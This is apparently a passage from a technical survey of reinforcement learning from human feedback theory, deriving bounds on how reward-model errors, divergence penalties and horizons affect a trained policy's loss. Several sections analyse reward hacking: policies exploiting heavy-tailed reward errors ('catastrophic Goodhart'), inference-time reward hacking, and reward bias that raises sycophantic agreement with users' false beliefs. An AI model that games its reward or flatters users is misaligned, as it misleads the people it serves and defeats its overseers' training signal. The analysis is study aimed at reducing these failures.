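The reward error enters squared when optimization is exact. Inexact optimization adds a cross term, the product of ω and √τ, which can be as large as the other two terms together. For example, let η = 1, let π0 be uniform over two responses, A and B, with equal true rewards, and let the estimated reward of A be 0.2 higher than that of B. The Gibbs policy π̂ chooses A with probability 0.550 and has a loss of 0.0050. A policy that overshoots and chooses A with probability 0.599 has τ = 0.0049. Its loss is 0.0196, about twice the sum of the two separate losses, and the bound is 0.0197. If training stops early and leaves the policy at π0, τ is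 0.0050 but the loss is zero, because the optimization error cancels the reward error.

With a fixed τ, improving the reward model eventually stops helping. The table takes η = 1 and τ = 0.02.

| ω | ηω²/8 | Bound with τ = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.0200 | 0.080 |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.025 |

τ is hard to measure for a neural network. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) bounds a related optimization error by the size of the gradient, but it measures that error relative to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Training a network is non-convex, so a stationary point may be worse than the best policy, and a small gradient does not guarantee a small τ.

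*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) contains an older kind of bound, in which both errors enter linearly. If a policy update's optimizer falls short by δ and its value estimates are off by at most ε, then at each state the new policy's average advantage over the old one is at least the KL penalty minus (δ + 2ε). If the update can choose any distribution over actions, the bound above replaces δ + 2ε with (√δ + ε√(η/2))². With η = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this reduces the subtracted amount from 0.21 to 0.029. The linear bound also covers updates without a KL penalty, where a linear loss is unavoidable.

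### A restricted set of policies

If a developer can choose only between two policies, the loss can be linear in the reward error even with the KL penalty. Let η = 1 and let π0 be uniform over A and B. One allowed policy chooses A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so both have the same KL penalty. If A is truly better by 0.1 but B is estimated to be better by 0.001, the developer picks the wrong policy and loses 0.08 relative to the right one. The error in the estimated reward difference is ω = 0.101, for which the squared bound is 0.0013. Halving both the true and estimated reward differences halves the loss.

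Neither allowed policy is close to π*, which chooses A with probability 0.525, and the linear loss comes from this distance. Let κ be the gap of the best allowed policy π_c on the true objective, and let G be the gap of the allowed policy π̃ that scores highest on Ĵ. Since π̃ scores at least as high as π_c on the estimated objective,

G − κ = J(π_c) − J(π̃) ≤ E_π̃[Δ] − E_{π_c}[Δ] ≤ ω · TV(π̃, π_c)

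By the variational formula and Pinsker's inequality, π̃ is within √(ηG/2) of π* in total variation, and π_c is within √(ηκ/2). The triangle inequality then gives G − κ ≤ ω√(η/2) · (√G + √κ). Dividing both sides by √G + √κ leaves

G ≤ ( √κ + ω√(η/2) )²

In the example, κ is 0.329, the bound is 0.416 and G is 0.409. The linear part of the bound is ω√(2ηκ), which is small if some allowed policy comes close to the optimum.

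If the class contains π*, κ is zero and G is at most ηω²/2. The squared law therefore requires only that the class contain the optimal policy, though the constant is four times as large. An example with η = 1 and two responses with equal true rewards nearly attains this bound. The estimate puts response A ahead by 0.2, and the class contains only the uniform policy and one that chooses A with probability 0.599. The second policy scores slightly higher on Ĵ but loses 0.0197, against a bound of 0.02.

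*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) makes this assumption, called policy realizability, for language models with a fixed architecture and variable weights. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) instead searches the Gibbs policies of all candidate rewards, a class that contains π* whenever the candidates include the true reward. A fixed network is unlikely to represent π* exactly, but the linear term is smaller than the squared term when κ is below ηω²/8.

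A convex class also keeps the squared law, even if π* is far outside it, provided we measure the loss against the best policy in the class. A class is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Let π̂ now denote the best policy in the class on Ĵ, and let π be any other member. Moving from π̂ a little toward π stays inside the class, so it cannot raise Ĵ. The adjusted reward under r̂, r̂(a) − (1/η) log(π̂(a)/π0(a)), therefore has an average under π no higher than under π̂. Substituting this into the definition of Ĵ gives

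Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π) ≥ (1/η) · KL(π‖π̂)

For the class's best policy on J, which we call π_c again, this and Pinsker's inequality give

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ ω·TV − (2/η)·TV² ≤ ηω²/8

where TV is the distance between π_c and π̂. The duality proof gives the same result, because forbidding policies outside a convex set does not reduce the curvature of the penalty inside it. Neural networks do not form a convex class, since the average of two networks' output probabilities is usually not the output of any single network of the same size.

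### Raw reward as the measure of loss

Many developers care about the quality of responses and not about the KL penalty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes this as a common practical case, in which one wants to match the KL-regularized optimum but counts only the unpenalized cost. The derivative of the interpolating policy gives the change in raw reward:

E_π̂[r] − E_π*[r] = η · ∫₀¹ Cov_{π_t}(r, Δ) dt ≈ η · Cov_π*(r, Δ)

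The covariance is positive when the estimate tends to overrate good responses and negative when it tends to overrate bad ones. It is usually nonzero, so the change in raw reward is first-order in the error. If the true rewards span a range R, the change is at most R times the total variation distance, so it is at most ηRω/4.

In the example with true rewards 1 and 0, η = 1 and a uniform π0, an estimated difference of 1.2 raises the raw reward by 0.037 relative to π* and the KL divergence by 0.041, so J falls by 0.004. An estimated difference of 0.8 lowers the raw reward by about as much. If the reward estimate for every response is unbiased, the covariance averages to zero over many datasets, and the expected loss in raw reward is again second-order. But a developer who trains only once gets a first-order change in raw reward whose sign depends on the data.

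The same formula applies to any other property of the responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses it for the rate at which a model agrees with a user's false belief. From π0 to the trained policy, the average of any bounded quantity g changes by its covariance with exp(η r̂) under π0, divided by the normalizing constant. When η is small (a strong penalty), this is roughly η · Cov_π0(g, r̂). Sycophancy therefore rises if the reward model scores agreement above correction on average. Replacing π0 with π* and r̂ with Δ gives the effect of the error alone.

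Suppose π* agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model overrates every agreeing response by 0.2, with η = 1 and no other errors. The learned policy then agrees 34.4% of the time, and J falls by 0.0044. If the reward model overrates agreement by only 0.1, the policy agrees 32.1% of the time and J falls by 0.0011. Halving the bias cuts the increase in agreement to about half and the loss in J to about a quarter, so behaviour can change noticeably even when the loss in J is small.

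### The wrong inverse temperature

Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on the policy as multiplying η by it. So if the developer trains on the true reward with inverse temperature η′, but we measure the result with η, the mismatch has the same effect as a reward error of

(η′/η − 1) · r

and costs at most (η′ − η)²R²/(8η). For the true rewards 1 and 0, training at η′ = 2 and measuring at η = 1 loses 0.067, and the bound is 0.125. With an estimated reward, the effective error is (η′/η) · r̂ − r, which combines both mistakes.

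*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. This makes η′ depend on the estimate, but also makes the loss in raw reward second order. Let η be the inverse temperature at which the optimal policy for the true reward, π*, has the target divergence. Then π̂ and π* have the same KL penalty, which cancels when we subtract their values of J, so the loss in raw reward equals (1/η) · KL(π̂‖π*).

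For example, suppose three responses have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, π0 is uniform, η = 1, and the estimate overrates only the middle response.

| Overrating of the middle response | Raw reward lost at the same η | Raw reward lost at the same KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.0102 | 0.0045 |
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0011 |

If a developer compares two reward models at equal KL divergence from π0, the loss in raw reward should therefore be quadratic in the estimation error. At equal η, the change in raw reward should be linear in the error.

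Increasing η with a fixed estimate can raise the expected true reward at first and lower it later, because its rate of change, Cov_π̂(r, r̂), can change sign as the policy shifts toward responses with high estimated scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for every bounded, non-negative true reward, the expected true reward either changes in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. This is false for some such rewards. Suppose the estimated scores of responses from π0 are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 for scores between 0.7 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is 0.20 at η = 0, 0.39 at η = 5, 0.06 at η = 50 and 0.99 at η = 5,000, so it has two turning points. It is guaranteed to have at most one if the average true reward, as a function of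 the estimated score, has at most one.

### Reward models that cannot represent the truth

More data reduce the error only if the candidate reward functions include the true one. Hong and colleagues drop this assumption and write ζ for the largest error of the best candidate. Suppose the candidates are all the functions that give A and B equal rewards, and A is truly better by 2ζ. The best candidate is then wrong by ζ on each response. With a uniform π0, every Gibbs policy from this class splits evenly between A and B, so the loss is (1/η) · log cosh(ηζ), about ηζ²/2, however many ratings the developer collects.

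Their June 2026 result concerns a learner that collects ratings over T rounds. In each round, the algorithm fits the reward by least squares and adds an uncertainty bonus plus ζ to each response's estimate. It then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 and samples a response from the Gibbs policy. With high probability, the total loss is at most of order

η · ( d · log(N_R·T/δ) + T·ζ² )

where d is the eluder dimension, N_R the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed failure probability. The first term grows only logarithmically with T, so its contribution per round vanishes. The second contributes ηζ² in every round. With η = 1, ζ = 0.05, d = 20 and a logarithm of 20, the terms are equal after 160,000 rounds, ignoring constants. After that, most of the loss comes from the limits of the reward class.

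The proof relies on adding the bonus ζ, which ensures that the estimate is never too low. As a result, the average squared error along the path from π* to π̂ is largest under π̂. People are rating responses from π̂, so the data control the error where it is largest. The learner must know ζ to add the bonus. When ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues propose running the algorithm with several candidate values and choosing one with a standard model-selection method, at some loss of efficiency.

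Because ζ is the worst error over all prompts and responses, a single response that the class cannot fit weakens the guarantee even if no policy produces it. Hong and colleagues leave to future work a version that measures the error only on responses that policies produce. For the variant that swaps the two policies in the KL divergence, *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) still lists misspecified rewards as an open problem.

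### Errors without an upper limit

The formula (η/2) · Var_π*(Δ) can fail even when the variance is finite. Suppose there are infinitely many responses, numbered k = 1, 2, 3, …, and π0 produces response k with probability 0.924/k⁴. All true rewards are zero, so π* = π0, but the estimate gives response k a reward of k. The mean square of the error under π0 is the sum of 0.924/k², which is finite, so the variance is finite too. The normalizing constant of the learned policy is the sum of 0.924 · exp(ηk)/k⁴, which is infinite for every η > 0. So the Gibbs policy for r̂ does not exist, and the estimated objective has no maximum.

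A policy can exploit this while staying close to π0 in KL divergence. Suppose it copies π0 99.9% of the time and returns response number one million the rest of the time. Its estimated reward rises by about 1,000, while its KL divergence from π0 is only 0.047. If it returns that response half the time, its estimated reward rises by about 500,000 and its KL divergence is 27. With η = 1, the second policy scores much higher on the estimated objective, although its true loss is 27. Using a response with larger k raises the estimated objective further, and the true loss grows without limit.

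Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. They split the estimated reward into true utility plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the estimated reward under π0 is heavy-tailed, then for any target there is a policy with an average estimated reward above the target and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π0. Such a policy may be no better than π0 in true utility. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful when people optimize for it. If instead the error and the utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

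The policy π̂ exists at a given η only if the average of exp(ηr̂) under π0 is finite. A light tail does not guarantee this at every η. For example, if the probability of an error above z falls like exp(−z) and the true reward is bounded, π̂ exists for η < 1 but not for η ≥ 1.

Language models have a limited response length, so they can produce only finitely many responses. Every reward therefore has a maximum, ω is finite, and the squared bound technically holds. But if the largest error is 1,000, neither the squared nor the linear bound is informative. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested whether rewards look heavy-tailed over the range a policy could reach. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The distributions looked light-tailed, although Starling's results on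 random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial inputs with high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the base model and gain less than 0.03 in estimated reward, which would not offset the KL penalty.

These tests cover only two reward models, and they measure the reward itself because nobody can observe the error directly. A light-tailed reward suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but does not prove it.

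The simplest protection is to clip the estimated reward to a range that contains the true reward, as Hong and colleagues' algorithm does. Clipping never increases the error on any response, and it limits ω to twice the length of the range. Another option is to penalize rare responses more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. For the policy that returns response number one million 0.1% of the time, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 42, while the KL divergence is 0.047. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the estimated reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments it also reduced the extreme scores that policies reached, but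 they created the heavy tails artificially, by altering the rewards or attacking the reward model.

### Responses that the reference policy never writes

If π0 gives a response probability zero, the KL penalty stops π* and π̂ from producing it, and errors in its estimated reward have no effect on the gap. The squared bound still holds, but it does not measure the loss from never producing that response. If π0 gives the only correct answer to a prompt probability zero, π* does too, and a policy that always answers that prompt wrongly may have a gap of zero.

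The bound still holds when π0 gives a response a very small positive probability, since ηω²/8 does not depend on π0. Liu's upper bound for sequential decisions has the same property. But in practice, π* may still rarely produce that response. If π0 produces the best answer with probability 10⁻¹² and η = 1, that answer needs a reward about 28 higher than the others before π* produces it half the time.

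Zero and tiny probabilities are more of a problem when optimization is inexact. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* gives the example of a policy that differs from the optimum by putting a small probability ε on a response that π0 never writes. Its total variation distance from the optimum is only ε, but its regularized loss is infinite. Even if π̂ gives the response probability exp(−100), shifting 1% of the policy's output to it makes τ about 0.94 at η = 1. A trained policy can therefore look almost identical to π̂ in samples and still be far from it on the objective.

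Many proofs exclude such cases by assuming a limit on the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* requires the logarithm of this ratio to stay between −ηV and ηV for every policy in the class, where V is a constant. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that exact Gibbs policies meet this condition when the rewards are bounded. For an imperfectly trained policy, the limit is an additional assumption.

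## Does the squared bound hold for other penalties and for multi-step decisions?

The proofs of the squared bound used two properties of the KL penalty. The optimal policy has a closed formula, and the penalty is curved, so a small reward error moves the policy only a little. Only the curvature matters, since penalties without a Gibbs formula can also make the loss quadratic in the error. Where a penalty is nearly flat, the same error can cause a loss hundreds of times as large.

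### Penalties with more or less curvature

An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the probability ratio w(a) = π(a)/π0(a) and averages the result over responses from π0:

D_f(π‖π0) = Σ_a π0(a) · f(w(a))

The function w·log w gives the KL divergence used so far, also known as the reverse KL. The function (w − 1)²/2 gives the χ² divergence, and −log w gives the forward KL, KL(π0‖π), with the two policies swapped.

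With the penalty (1/η)·D_f, the second derivative of the penalty with respect to π(a) is f″(w(a))/(η·π0(a)). The larger it is, the less an error moves the probability of response a. If π* gives every response a positive probability, convex duality turns this into a small-error formula:

gap ≈ (η/2) · Σ_a [π0(a)/f″(w(a))] · (Δ(a) − c)²

Here w is evaluated at π*, and c is the average of Δ with the weights in square brackets. For the reverse KL, f″(w) = 1/w, so the weights are π*(a) and the formula reduces to the earlier (η/2) · Var_π*(Δ).

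The table shows the loss under three penalties for the earlier rare-response example, with η = 10 and the rare response's reward overestimated by 1. Each loss is measured under that penalty's own objective.

| Penalty | f″(w) | Weight on the squared error | Learned probability of the rare response | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| χ² | 1 | π0(a) | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| reverse KL | 1/w | π(a) | 0.69 | 0.57 |
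| forward KL | 1/w² | π(a)²/π0(a) | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The χ² penalty keeps its full curvature however far a response's probability rises above π0. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that this removes the need for coverage. If f is α-strongly convex, which for a smooth f means that f″ is at least α everywhere, their dual Bregman argument bounds the gap by a term of order

(η/α) · E_π0[Δ²]

The χ² divergence has α = 1. The squared reward error is averaged over π0, whose responses people rated, so an ordinary least-squares fit controls it. About η · log N_R / (αε) ratings are then enough for a suboptimality gap of ε, without pessimism or a factor of C*. A lower bound of the same order shows that no method can do better in general.

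The bound does not depend on coverage because the χ² penalty keeps every policy close to π0. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies π0(a) by 1 + η(r(a) − λ), or by zero if that is negative, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is at most 1 + η, which is 11 at η = 10, whereas under the reverse KL it can reach 22,000. The cap makes estimation easier, but it also limits how much the policy can favor good responses. If the rare response in the example really were better by 1, the χ² optimum would produce it only 0.11% of the time, against 69% for the reverse KL.

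The reverse KL cannot have a bound of this kind because f″(w) = 1/w falls towards zero as a response becomes more probable. Its duality bound contains the largest error over all responses, not the average under π0. Converting that average to the errors that matter introduces the factor C* from the earlier lower bound.

In a simulation by Zhao, Ji and colleagues with 100 possible responses, the reference policy consistently affected the loss under the reverse KL, but under χ² the losses for the three reference policies nearly coincided once the samples were large. In a two-response problem, they shrank α in proportion to 1/n, and the loss stayed level as n grew, as expected if the loss is proportional to 1/(αn).

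### The forward KL

The forward KL penalizes a policy for abandoning responses that π0 writes often, and it charges little for making a rare response common. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (May 2026) lists several recent fine-tuning methods that use this penalty or behave as if they did. Its optimal policy is

π*(a) = π0(a) / (η · (λ − r(a)))

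where λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one.

The squared bound with constant 1/8 is false for the forward KL, because the curvature f″(w) = 1/w² is close to zero for responses that π makes much more probable than π0 does. Suppose π0 gives responses A and B a probability of 0.0001 each and response C the rest, with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and η = 10. The optimal policy chooses A and B 45% of the time each. If the estimated reward for A is 0.0001 too high, the learned policy chooses A 81% of the time and B 9%. The loss is about 0.00001, roughly 800 times ηω²/8.

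The May 2026 paper proves that the strong-convexity constant of the forward KL can be proportional to the smallest probability that π0 gives any response. The bound from the duality argument would then include the inverse of that probability, which is 10,000 in the example. This amounts to requiring that π0 cover every response well.

The mean-value proof also fails for the forward KL. For the reverse KL, pessimism makes the average squared error along the path from π* to π̂ largest at π*. For the forward KL, the average carries the extra weight π(a)/π0(a), so it can rise or fall along the path even when the estimate never exceeds the true reward. It can rise if the policy produces the responses whose rewards are most underestimated less often than π0 does.

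An earlier analysis by Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, avoided the problem by giving up the fast rate. It assumes that π0 covers every policy within a certain forward KL divergence of it, and its bound requires on the order of 1/ε² samples. The squared bound applies directly to their reverse-KL result, because a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties to several reference models equals, up to a constant, the reverse KL to the normalized geometric mean of those models. That mean can replace π0 in every formula, and the bound ηω²/8 stays the same.

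The May 2026 proof reaches 1/ε by putting the loss on both sides of an inequality. Let g(a) = r(a) − r̂(a), which is nonnegative because r̂ is a pessimistic estimate, and let y(a) = 1 − π̂(a)/π*(a) be the relative drop in the probability of response a from π* to π̂.

1. The gap has an exact formula in terms of the drops:

gap = (1/η) · Σ_a π0(a) · φ(y(a)), where φ(y) = −y − log(1 − y)

2. Because π̂ is the best policy for r̂, the older linear argument gives gap ≤ Σ_a π*(a) · g(a) · y(a).

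3. For any z ≥ 0, the product z·y is at most φ(y) + z − log(1 + z). Choosing z(a) = 2η · g(a) · π*(a)/π0(a) and summing gives

2 · gap ≤ gap + (1/η) · Σ_a π0(a) · (z(a) − log(1 + z(a)))

4. Subtracting the gap from both sides and using z − log(1 + z) ≤ z²/2 gives

gap ≤ 2η · Σ_a (π*(a)²/π0(a)) · Δ(a)²

The learned policy no longer appears in the bound, so it is enough for the data to cover π*. The expression z − log(1 + z) is approximately quadratic when z is small and almost linear when z is large. The squared law therefore holds only when the errors are below about 1/η divided by the probability ratio π*/π0. In the example, the ratio is 4,500, and even an error of 0.0001 is too large.

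The sum in step 4 is at most C*² · E_π0[Δ²], which leads to the following sample sizes, up to logarithms.

| Rewards | Enough samples | Necessary samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S prompts, A unrelated responses each | η·S·A·C*²/ε | η·S·A/ε |
| N_R candidate reward functions | η·C*·D²_π*·log N_R/ε | no fast-rate bound known |

The lower bound uses a uniform π0, for which C* is of order one, so it does not show the effect of coverage. The two entries in the first row differ by a factor of 4 when C* = 2 and by a factor of 10,000 when C* = 100. The small-error formula suggests that the upper bound is closer to the truth. When each estimate is an average of ratings, its variance is about one over the number of ratings, and the formula gives a loss proportional to the sum of (π*/π0)² over prompts and responses. That sum can come close to S·A·C*².

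The slow 1/√n rate also returns here when the penalty is weak. For two responses, the paper proves a lower bound of order min{η/n, 1/√n}, with the same transition between rates as for the reverse KL.

### Errors along a sequence of decisions

In a multi-step problem, an agent in state s picks an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a random next state, with the KL penalty applied at every step. Rewards and penalties t steps ahead are weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. V*(s) is the best attainable total from state s, and the action value Q*(s,a) is the reward for a plus γ times the expected V* of the next state.

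In each state the optimal policy is the Gibbs policy with Q* in place of the reward. The variational formula for that state is

V*(s) = E_π[Q*(s,a)] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π0) + (1/η) · KL(π‖π*)

for any policy π. Replacing Q* by its definition and applying the formula again in the next state, and so on, gives

V*(s) − V^π(s) = (1/η) · E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π*(·|s_t)) ]

The left side is the gap of π starting from state s, and the expectation is over the states that π itself visits. Liu attributes the identity to work from 2017 and 2020. When a language model writes one token at a time and there is no discounting, the sum is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses, so treating a response as a single action gives the same result.

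If the learned policy is the Gibbs policy for an estimate Q̂, each term of the sum is a single-step gap with error Q̂ − Q* and is at most ηω²/8, where ω is now the spread of that error across the actions in the state. With η = 1, a spread of 0.2 in every state and 10 effective steps, the total loss is at most 0.05. Bounding the loss at each step by the spread itself would give a total bound of 2.

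### Why the horizon enters as H³

Liu studies how many samples such an agent needs when it knows the rewards but has to learn the transition probabilities. The agent draws N next states for each state-action pair from a simulator and computes the optimal policy for the estimated transitions. The largest error in Q̂ is about √(H³/N). Squaring this error, multiplying by η and summing over H effective steps gives a loss of order ηH⁴/N.

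This sum assumes the worst possible error at every step, although the errors at successive steps are closely related. The error in Q̂ at a state is roughly the expected total of the transition errors that the agent will meet from there on. Each action, and each random transition after it, updates the expected value of that total. These updates are uncorrelated, so their variances over all H steps add up to the variance of the total, whereas the naive sum counts the largest possible variance H times.

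To bound the second moment of the total, Liu multiplies the sum of the squared one-step errors by H. That sum is of order H²/N because the variation in V* along a trajectory cannot exceed the variation in the agent's total reward, which is at most H. The result is H³/N, and separate arguments control the KL terms. Up to logarithms, the loss is at most of order

min{ √(H³/N), ηH³/N }

once N exceeds a multiple of H. With K state-action pairs, the total number of samples for a gap of ε is of order K·H³/(ε · max{ε, 1/η}) + K·H. The best earlier guarantee with a simulator had H⁵ in the fast regime.

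The lower bound uses the problem from Liu's simulation of the two regimes, in which each of two actions starts a loop of rewarded steps that ends at random. If the two ending probabilities differ by about 1/√(HN), N samples are too few to determine which loop lasts longer, and the action values differ by about √(H³/N). The earlier two-response argument then gives a lower bound that matches the upper bound when ε is below about min{H, ηH²}. This lower bound holds even for an algorithm that chooses where to sample as it goes. When η is below about 1/H, the case of ε between ηH² and ηH³ remains open.

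Liu raised H from 20 to 320 on this problem with η = 1 and found that the loss multiplied by N grew like H^3.02. The loops cause the third power, because the agent repeats a transition about H times and any error in its estimate counts each time. When Liu replaced each loop with a chain of separate states, the exact constant grew like H^2.06. The same effect makes uniform sampling inefficient. On the loop problem with H = 20, sampling influential transitions more often cut the loss by a factor of 2.57.

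These numbers are for an agent that knows its rewards and has to learn its environment. A language model's transitions are known exactly, since each added token determines the resulting text, but its reward has to be learned. So the trajectory identity applies to language models, but the H³ does not measure their reward error.

### Recorded trajectories and exploration without rewards

An agent that has only recorded trajectories cannot choose which states to sample. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) analyse Q-learning in this setting in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*. Q-learning adjusts the estimate Q̂ after each recorded transition, without first building a model of the environment. Each trajectory has a fixed number of steps H, and the transition probabilities may differ from step to step.

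The trajectory identity averages over states that the learned policy visits, while the data need only cover those that the optimal policy visits. Without pessimism, the proof has to compare the two policies' state distributions, and the number of transitions it requires is of order

η · exp(ηH(H+1)) · H⁸ · S·A·C*/ε

With η = 1 and H = 5, the exponential alone is about 10¹³. Shrinking η to about 1/H² removes it, but Hao and colleagues note that π0 may then already be good enough to make the problem trivial.

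With pessimism, the estimates never exceed Q*, and the gap is at most η times the sum over steps of the average squared error in Q̂ under the optimal policy. The exponential factor disappears, and the requirement falls to ηH⁷SAC*/ε. Nobody has shown that the H⁷ factor is necessary. Liu names offline data as a natural next problem.

One of the two goals Tiapkin and colleagues consider for an agent that explores without rewards is to maximize trajectory entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's whole path is. This entropy is the sum of the entropy of the transitions, which acts as a reward, and the entropy of the policy in each visited state, which acts as the penalty. The squared bound applies, and on the order of H⁸S⁴A/ε trajectories are enough.

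The visitation entropy, which measures how evenly the agent visits states and actions at each step, does not split in this way, and the paper's best bound for it is of order H²SA/ε². Even for the trajectory entropy, the fast rate helps only when ε is extremely small. The paper's simpler algorithm needs about H³SA/ε² trajectories, so with H = S = 10 and ignoring constants, the fast bound is smaller only for ε below about 10⁻⁸.

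### Preferences that no single reward explains

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each response by a known feature vector φ(a) of length at most 1 and model the probability of preferring a to b as

σ( φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b) )

They also allow functions other than the logistic σ. The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. If responses A, B and C lie at equal angles on a circle and Θ is a quarter turn scaled by 0.98, raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time.

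Without a reward, there is no best response, so the aim is a policy that no opponent can beat. One player picks a policy π, the other a policy π′, and the first player's score is the probability that raters prefer its response, minus its own penalty, plus the opponent's:

G(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − ψ(π)/η + ψ(π′)/η

Here ψ is the penalty function, for example the KL divergence from π0. Two identical policies score 1/2. The dual gap measures how far below 1/2 the best opponent can push a policy:

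dual gap of π = 1/2 − min over π′ of G(π, π′)

The dual gap is zero when π is an equilibrium, a policy that does at least as well as any opponent. In the cyclic example with η = 10, a uniform π0 and the KL penalty, the dual gap is 0 for the uniform policy and 0.21 for a policy that always answers A, because the opponent can favour C.

The learned policy is the equilibrium for an estimate Θ̂. Let e² be the average squared length of (Θ − Θ̂)φ(a) over its responses. If the penalty has modulus μ in the L1 norm, the theorem gives, for the logistic model,

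dual gap ≤ ( η/(8μ) + 1/4 ) · e²

For the KL penalty μ is 1, so the coefficient η/8 reappears, although e measures a different error.

The proof again bounds the loss in terms of itself. Let π̃ be the best opponent of the learned policy π̂, and write X for the dual gap. When both responses come from the same policy, the errors in the score cancel because Θ − Θ̂ is skew-symmetric. The first-order part of X is therefore at most proportional to e times the L1 distance between π̂ and π̃. Strong convexity bounds the square of that distance by 2ηX/μ, since an opponent that copied π̂ would only get an even score. So X is at most a multiple of e·√X plus a multiple of e², and solving for X gives a bound proportional to e². The proof does not use a Gibbs formula, so the theorem covers the χ² penalty as well as the reverse KL. It also covers the forward KL, but the bound then depends on the smallest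 probability in π0.

Turning the bound into a number of comparisons brings back strong assumptions. Lee and colleagues require the available responses to cover all d feature directions, with a constant C_min that measures how well they do. If the learner samples from its current equilibrium policy in each of T rounds, the total dual gap is at most of order

min{ η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min, d²·√(T/C_min) }

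For d = 10, C_min = 0.1 and η = 1, the logarithmic expression becomes the smaller one only after tens of billions of comparisons, ignoring constants and further logarithms.
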